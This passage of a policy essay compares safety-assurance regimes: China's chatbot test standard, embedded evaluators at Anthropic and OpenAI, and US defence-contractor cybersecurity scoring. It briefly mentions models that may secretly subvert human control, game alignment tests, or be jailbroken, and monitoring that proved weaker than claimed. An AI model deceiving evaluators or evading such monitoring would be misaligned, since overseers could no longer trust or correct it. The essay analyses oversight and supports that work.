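Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of missing it. A service that answered a million such questions a day would give about 100 catastrophic answers. Even a perfect score of 1,000 out of 1,000 is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million.

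Random sampling also does not imitate someone trying to cause harm, who can keep rewording a request until one version works. Bit Wise noted that the draft national standard did not require deliberate attempts to trick a model into answering, and the final version still measures output with banks of questions.

### A precise mark for a disputed list

The 90% mark is clear, but it often depends on unclear judgements about individual answers. Each company writes its own questions and its own procedure for deciding whether an answer contains one of the risks. Officials can read both, but two companies that score 92% may have used very different tests. "Harming the national image" is at least as vague as "some major non-compliance" when applied to a café kitchen, and the standard has no equivalent of the Food Standards Agency's long descriptions of each score.

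Much of the list concerns politics. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the process covers user safety but gives priority to the regime's political security. The numbers mostly support this. The category that includes political risks is tied for the highest minimum number of test questions, and it is the only one that requires at least 200 blocked keywords per risk, twice as many as discrimination. Three of the five categories require no blocked keywords and no entries in the bank of questions to refuse.

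A model that scores higher on political questions can be less truthful. When the Financial Times reported on Chinese chatbots, most refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and some companies had chosen to reject every question about Xi Jinping. A foreign government could copy the standard's structure without wanting these refusals.

The list also covers non-political subjects, such as privacy, discrimination and threats to health, that most countries' standards would include. Woo reports that researchers outside China found Chinese chatbots often safer by some measures, as they produced less violence and pornography and were less likely to steer people towards self-harm. That is some evidence for the Chinese approach, but it does not show that the 90% mark caused the difference, because companies also filter their services and the Chinese internet is already censored.

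### Cyberattacks and weapons

The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks. The draft national standard dropped the passage, and the final version did not restore it.

An answer that helped someone make a weapon could still count as unacceptable under a broader heading, such as endangering national security, but it would then be one of the 100 failures that the 90% mark allows. The standard sets no separate limit for such answers. It also does not measure whether a model can break into a computer network, the ability that the American review is meant to detect.

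Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Woo that recent tests found Chinese chatbots easier to jailbreak in English than American ones. He said a determined user could still trick them into revealing dangerous information. A filing number is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot resists the misuse that worries most Western regulators.

### Training to the test

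The 2025 standard suggests that developers build a bank of questions that cause risky answers, use it to improve the model, and then retest it. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but the standard does not require a company to keep those questions out of the bank it uses for the final score. A model could therefore pass because it was trained on the test questions.

There is good evidence that companies prepare specifically for the official tests. Bit Wise's interviews describe several rounds of retraining until the CAC is satisfied. In December 2025 Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the business, that specialised agencies had emerged to help companies pass. This does not prove that the models behave worse with real users than in the tests, and some of the preparation presumably makes them comply better in ordinary use too.

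Officials keep their test questions secret, which makes memorising answers harder. The secrecy becomes less effective each time a company fails, adjusts its model and tries again. An agency with many clients can learn from all of their attempts.

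## Private evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The private evaluators who started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of 2026 can examine unreleased models and training records, and talk to some of the people who build the models. Unlike Chinese officials, who can keep a chatbot offline until it passes their tests, they cannot block a release.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that a model can do serious damage while only its developer is using it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened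 much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-level access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk-assessment teams. It adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

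METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

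METR published its first high-access assessment under terms that gave Anthropic broader redaction rights. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had started the work in August, before Anthropic announced the narrower terms, which may explain why Anthropic had broader rights here. METR could still disclose that the redactions mattered and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

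METR took no payment for that assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, and their agency can punish it, whereas no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the terms came out, argued that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's main leverage is publicity, since removing a well-known evaluator would make Anthropic look very bad.

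### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four "embedded assessors". OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Each has a separate task:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
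| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error; a second study of monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |

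Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". The nonprofit will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It will also see selected tests and many transcripts from earlier ones. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

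Critics focused on the limits on evaluators' conversations with employees. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

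OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it hopes to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also told NPR, correctly, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, so the company is helping to write the standard for how evaluators inspect it.

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, but an employee's warning may be valuable because no document records the problem. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe these limits as essential to the agreement.

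The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is harder to defend. The strongest argument for embedding evaluators is that the worst problems can appear before release, yet the public will learn only about released models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's executives, but outsiders will not know what it read or whether it acted.

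These terms still improve on OpenAI's earlier ones. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing anything and to keep the contract's terms confidential. According to Apollo, OpenAI now cannot demand a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce is not accepting payment, although OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment, by contrast, looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a specialist who helps the developer debug its training is not checking the developer on the public's behalf.

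If OpenAI dislikes the findings, it can decline to renew the pilots instead of ending them early. OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore still be negotiating access for that assessment when it publishes its first report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic periodically publishes a report on the risks from its models. Much of the August *Risk Report* (2026) concerns misalignment. The report argues that Anthropic's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably catch much of the harm in time. It includes a review of this argument by Claude, one of the company's own models.

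On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

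The reasons for judging a model safe matter more than the verdict. Safeguards that work may also keep the next model safe, but a verdict based on a model's limited ability to cause harm no longer applies once Anthropic trains a more capable one.

This review did not come from the new arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

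METR had reached a similar split verdict in May on another risk, that AI could take over research and development. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could compare them.

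METR staff embedded at Anthropic, equal to about two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks from August studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

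METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed the decision to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. The announcement followed a public challenge that no outsider could have made from published data, but the timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

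### What METR measured Anthropic against

METR had no official pass mark for any of these reviews. It judged whether the evidence supported Anthropic's own claims, such as "catastrophic risk is low". This is stricter than checking whether Anthropic followed its own plan, and it does not compare the company with its competitors.

But whether a reviewer calls a risk low depends on what they count as low and how much evidence they want. Suppose one evaluator thinks a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe and another thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. Both might call the risk "low", and a reader would think they agreed.

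The early warning threshold gave METR a more definite standard to work with, but Anthropic wrote that too. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but an outside evaluator who objects to the change cannot block it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". AI companies don't make standardised claims that can be cleanly confirm​ed or refuted, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence, since a field cannot develop standards while relying on the private judgement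 of a few experts.

That is a good argument against long redactions, but not against evaluators, because somebody has to look at evidence that really would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators could also become a source of norm-based grading, because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers its earlier assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator who knows what four companies do, and has no fixed limit to apply, will find it natural to ask whether one company is worse than the other three.

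### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, five weeks before it named its evaluators, OpenAI announced that it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Contact with METR is part of the dispute. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said its investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

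The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts can both be true, since a researcher could have broken a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Outsiders cannot judge whether the rule was reasonable, or whether OpenAI applied it fairly, without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share.

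Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful. Someone who notices a problem at OpenAI has to consider whether the evaluator is an approved contact, whether sharing the information is permitted, and what happened to three colleagues. An approved list makes some conversations clearly safe, but it also lets the company choose which employees can have them.

### Assurance levels and missing standards

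*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, offers a way to describe how much an evaluation can establish. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information, so even skilled testing of a public chatbot would not count as an audit.

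The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The auditor depends less on the company's word at each level:

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, relying heavily on information the company provides | The best existing practice; proposed as the minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
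| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access should grow with the audit's level and scope. It can include a model's internals, its training process, how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise data they are not allowed to see.

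METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, since it covers company practices and employees can speak fairly freely. Transluce's six weeks with selected models and tests look more like AAL-1. Neither evaluator could rule out deception, because someone searching a company's files on a company laptop may never learn about a file the company has moved.

The levels measure confidence in a finding, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond doubt that a developer meets a weak standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks standards and warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind the technology. They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards.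 They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just checking the ones a company has selected.

Several people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, so some of the organisations calling for more auditing would also do that auditing. They know better than almost anyone what their current access lets them see, but their stake in the work is another reason to have someone else approve the standards.

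### Who should pay the assessor

An assessor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it, even without a bribe or a fee tied to the result. After a harsh report, the company could hire a gentler assessor the next year. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered payment to all its outside assessors and that no payment ever depended on what they found. Under that policy, an assessor could still lose the next contract over a harsh report.

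There are decent arguments for making the company pay anyway. The company creates the risk and earns the profit, so taxpayers and donors shouldn't have to pay for the checking. OpenAI also argues that evaluators need stable funding, which is hard to dispute when a few dozen people do much of the work. A well-known assessor also has a reputation to lose if it approves a dangerous product.

Reputation only gives evaluators a reason to be careful if people find out about bad assessments. A food inspector who passes a filthy kitchen may hear about it within days. But if an AI evaluator calls a 1 in 20 risk of catastrophe "low", there is a 19 in 20 chance that no catastrophe happens and nobody notices the mistake.

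METR and Transluce avoid the problem by refusing fees for these assessments, but they still depend on donors, who have their own views and limited money. An evaluator also needs access, and if its reputation comes from seeing inside frontier companies, it might fear losing access more than losing a fee. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors.

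That comparison is fair, but most people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have worked, studied or lived near people who build them, and excluding them all would leave very few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest milder rules, including public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

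Alternatively, every large developer would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to choose and pay the assessors. Developers could then not reward a friendly assessor. By contrast, cloud companies that sell to the US government usually choose and pay their own assessors. New York's new AI office will collect its costs from large developers, so a similar levy for assessments is plausible.

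### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested something close to a common fund in a randomised trial. In Gujarat, India, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years, and randomly put about half of them under a new system. It changed several things at once:

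- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technical staff returned to some factories to repeat the auditors' measurements, a step known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The old system was largely worthless. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

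Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the incentives mattered, not just the choice of auditor. The factories' emissions also fell modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

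The trial is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects both what they report and what companies do. It cannot show how much each change contributed, because the factories got all the changes together. Central payment, for example, might have achieved little without the back-checks.

### What would work for AI

Central payment should transfer most easily. It requires a fund and somebody to run it, and does not depend on what the assessor measures.

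Random assignment is harder because only a few companies build frontier models, and the few organisations that can assess them have different specialities. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do much the same job. Drawing lots between Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, would make no sense. A public body could still choose the assessor for each task, which would stop companies from shopping around.

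Confidentiality also makes it harder to rotate evaluators. Every new team learns secrets that could help a competitor or a thief, and needs security checks and time to understand the company's systems. OpenAI has a good reason to screen Transluce's staff for security risks. It would be safer for an outside body to do the screening, so that the company could not use it to keep out a demanding evaluator.

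Back-checks work best with many measurements. If inspectors repeat one reading in five, chosen at random, they have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of an auditor's ten false readings. If the auditor instead files one yearly report with one false conclusion, the chance of rechecking it is only 20%. AI evaluators could improve these odds by breaking a report into many specific claims, each tied to a saved version of the model and a record of the test. A second team could then rerun a random selection of the tests. This would catch a careless or dishonest test, but not a bad judgement about what the results mean.

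The largest difference is that Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant. A factory was either above the limit or below it, so researchers could call a report false. METR can agree that a risk is low and still call the evidence inadequate without contradicting itself. Better incentives would make evaluators more willing to report what they find, but evaluators still wouldn't know how much risk is too much.

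### Government assessors

A government assessor doesn't need a company's fee and, in some places, can act without its permission. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and fine a developer that refuses, while METR can only complain in public. Government officials are also less likely to worry that a harsh report will end their relationship with the company.

The usual objection to government evaluators is that they lack the necessary skill. The EU's evaluation unit is small, and governments can rarely match AI companies' salaries, so a talented official may leave for one of the companies under inspection. Nonprofits have similar trouble, but they can usually hire faster and pay more than civil service pay scales allow. For a narrow technical question, such as whether training has taught a model to hide its reasoning, the best available assessor may well be private.

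Government testers who are independent of AI companies can still be influenced by politics. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic might reasonably trust METR to judge its models more fairly than an administration that had called the company a supply-chain risk. The public has also learned more from METR, which published its criticisms of Anthropic's evidence and marked the gaps. The US government's testers left Anthropic to announce their verdict on Fable's safeguards.

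A public agency could set the limits, guarantee access and pay for the evaluations from a levy, while private specialists from METR or Apollo do much of the testing. Some members of Congress also want government evaluators inside the companies, with a legal right to be there.

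## US defence contractors and their cybersecurity scores

Unlike METR at Anthropic, companies that handle sensitive US military information have a published list of requirements and a score that shows how many they have missed. NIST wrote the list, Special Publication 800-171, and anyone can read it for free. It protects "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings that are not classified but would still help an adversary. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from Congress's audit agency, says that the Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies. Since 2016 the department has required those that hold such information to meet the NIST requirements.

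### How the score works

The version now in force, Revision 2, has 110 requirements. Some are technical, such as multi-factor authentication, where users need a second proof of identity besides a password. Others concern people and paperwork, such as training staff and writing a security plan. A companion document breaks the requirements into 320 smaller points for an assessor to check.

The Defense Department wrote the scoring rule. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on how serious the gap is. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest score is −203. A contractor that met 70 requirements but missed 40 five-point ones would score −90.

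Suppose a small manufacturer of aircraft parts has four gaps:

| Unmet requirement | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Keep logs of activity on the computer system | 5 |
| Use multi-factor authentication for everyone (only administrators and remote users have it) | 3 |
| Disable accounts that nobody has used for a set period | 1 |
| Lock screens when users are inactive | 1 |

The manufacturer's score is 110 − 10 = 100. Under self-assessment, the manufacturer reports that number to the department and plans how to fix the gaps.

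The department's certification programme is stricter. A full certificate requires all 110 points. A contractor with at least 88 can get a conditional certificate and 180 days to meet the remaining requirements, but every requirement worth more than one point must already be in place, apart from a narrow exception for encryption. The manufacturer therefore fails with 100 points. If it fixes the logs and the authentication, its score rises to 108 and it can get a conditional certificate. China's 90% mark for chatbots has no such rule for the most serious failures.

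### Why self-assessment was not enough

For years the department mostly took contractors' word for their compliance. In 2019 its inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. According to GAO, the department created the certification programme in response.

The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the programme's private assessors, reports that when it had to meet the same 110 requirements, its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government inspection that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report a gap to their bosses are often admitting that they have done their own jobs badly. The Cyber AB has a stake in outside assessment, but this is a believable explanation for why an honest company might score itself too highly.

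The problem persisted in August 2026, when *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even though those scores had reached a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reported similar findings from surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell compliance products or services to contractors, so they benefit if contractors worry.

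### MORSECORP's two scores

MORSECORP, a software company in Massachusetts, had contracts with the Army and the Air Force. According to the Justice Department, it reported a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142.

MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's warning and three months after the government subpoenaed it. Foley (2025) reports that by then the company's head of security, Kevin Berich, had sued it on the government's behalf. The company settled in March 2025 for $4.6 million. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to reassess and promptly update its score.

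MORSECORP also admitted that it had not fully implemented the NIST requirements. Some of the gaps could have let an intruder take controlled defence information, according to JD Supra. The company had also used an outside email host without making sure the host met the government's security requirements for cloud services.

### How a false score becomes expensive

Berich sued under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against cheating the government. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim, and every invoice can count as a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company that avoids checking its claims can still be liable. The government challenged MORSECORP's invoices from January 2018 to February 2023, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case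 with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*.

The Act also gives an employee who has seen the real score a strong financial incentive to come forward. A private person who sues on the government's behalf receives part of the money recovered, and Berich's share was 18.5%, or $851,000.

To win such a case, the government has to prove that a statement was false and that it mattered to the decision to pay. A score makes falsity much easier to prove, because each lost point corresponds to a written requirement that investigators can check, such as keeping activity logs. If MORSECORP had promised only "appropriate" security, it could have argued that its judgement was reasonable, and the consultant's report would have been just a competing opinion. An AI developer that promises "robust safeguards" in its safety framework could make the same argument.

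But someone has to discover and report the false score. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the MORSECORP case as the ninth cybersecurity settlement since the Justice Department began a campaign against such fraud in 2021, and only the third about the NIST requirements. With so few cases, a careless contractor could reasonably expect never to face one. The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment failed even with the threat of a fraud case.

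### Private assessors and their assessors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, was meant to check contractors before they won a contract instead of suing them afterwards. The Defense Department established it in 2020 and simplified it after contractors complained about its cost and complexity. The version that took effect in December 2024 has three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
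|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information that is not public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, a private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information for the most critical programmes | The same 110, plus 24 more | A private assessor for the 110, then a government team, every three years |

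Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply, which gives the government another statement to use in a False Claims Act case. The requirements are public, but the scores go into government databases that the public cannot search.

A contractor chooses and pays its own private assessor, so the assessor may want to keep its client happy. To try to limit this risk, the programme requires assessors to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest and to report their complete results. Assessors who break these rules can lose their authorisation. Nobody may assess a company they helped prepare for assessment in the previous three years, and a certified assessor from outside the assessment team must review the team's work. Assessor firms may also sell practice assessments, and Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*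 describes guidance on what they must leave out of these to stay impartial.

The Cyber AB vets each assessor firm's finances, ownership and staff. The Defense Department does a separate background check, and a government team inspects the firm's own computer systems against the 110 requirements. A firm that misses even one requirement fails. Applicants, not the department, pay the Cyber AB for this work, so the accreditation body also depends on money from the organisations it oversees. However, the government inspection gives the department its own check on those organisations.

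### What the inspector general found

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 of the 48 assessor firms that the Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023. The Cyber AB and the department had properly checked ten of the twelve conditions for authorisation, but there were problems with the other two, signed agreements and qualified staff.

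The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two firms. Its chief executive said the documents might have gone missing when it moved to a new computer system. Without them, the Cyber AB could not use its power to remove a firm for breaking the rules.

The Cyber AB's checks on staff were weaker still. When a firm said it employed a certified assessor, the Cyber AB asked for the person's business email address and accepted the address as proof if it matched the firm's usual format. It did this for the assessors at seven firms and the quality reviewers at ten. An address can keep working after its owner has left, and it does not show what job the person does. At four firms, the Cyber AB had not verified that the quality reviewers were certified. Department officials said they had told the Cyber AB about this requirement, but they had never put it in writing.

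The auditors also watched government inspectors assess three firms that wanted to become assessors, and concluded that two should have failed because they did not meet a requirement to disable accounts after a set period without use. One firm had set no period. The inspectors passed it because it had only two employees and, in their view, met the requirement's "intent". The other firm disabled individual accounts after 90 days but had no rule for accounts that several people shared. The department later conceded the first mistake but disputed the second, saying the firm's cloud system did not allow shared accounts.

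Even a detailed standard therefore leaves inspectors some discretion. But because the requirement is public, the auditors could point to the words the inspectors had overlooked, and an outsider can follow the argument. The public cannot follow the US review of frontier AI models in this way.

The department only partly agreed with the audit's ten recommendations, and five remained unresolved when the report came out. It relied on the Cyber AB meeting an international standard for accreditation bodies and did not plan its own quality checks on the whole authorisation process. The Cyber AB had until at least December 2026 to meet that standard. The department promised to reauthorise every assessor firm before the firm could issue certificates under the new rules. The audit covered how firms became assessors, not how they later judged contractors, so it does not show that any contractor's certificate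 was wrong.

### The suspended phase

The department planned to introduce CMMC in stages over three years. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase II would have required private assessments for many new contracts from 10 November 2026.

On 13 July 2026 the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, suspended Phase II. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said the programme was driving innovative companies away from military work. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements. For now, the department checks compliance through self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections. A memo told officials to remove requirements for private assessments and Level 3 inspections from contracts and requests for bids, according to Cohen Seglias' *The Department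 of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, promised to publish the task force's report but would not name its members, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported that industry sent more than 1,100 responses and that Davies said over half supported the pause. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase II appears to have still been suspended when its original start date passed.

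### Cost, capacity and an old list

Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the companies that supply the Department of War. The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. When it suspended Phase II, it claimed that compliance costs drive companies away, relying on reports from the Small Business Administration.

The Cyber AB replies that most of the cost comes from meeting the NIST requirements, not from proving compliance to an assessor. Contractors already had to meet those requirements, so the suspension should save an honest company only the cost of the assessment and of preparing for it. A company that saves much more than that was probably not complying. The Cyber AB also notes that about 80% of assessor firms are small businesses that passed the inspection themselves. This argument is weaker because a cybersecurity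 firm should find the requirements easier to meet than a machine shop does.

Some of the preparation seems wasteful. The Cyber AB says it wrote documents in a particular style mainly to satisfy its assessor, and that much of this paperwork did little to reduce its risk. A certified company that makes a significant change to its network also has to pay for a complete new assessment, which discourages it from improving its security. The Cyber AB wants assessors to be able to check only what has changed.

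The shortage of assessors is harder to dispute. GAO counted 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. By August 2026 the Cyber AB reported more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors. Each assessment needs at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 people could staff at most about 370 assessments at once. Certificates rose from 932 in February, 36 of them conditional, to about 2,000 in August, an increase of roughly 180 a month. In Lopez (2026), *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, Davies says there were too few assessors for the November deadline. The Cyber AB had expected to have enough by the end of 2028.

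GAO had warned about this risk in March. The department had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors, and its officials thought they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO pointed out that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose. Four months later the department suspended the requirement for everyone.

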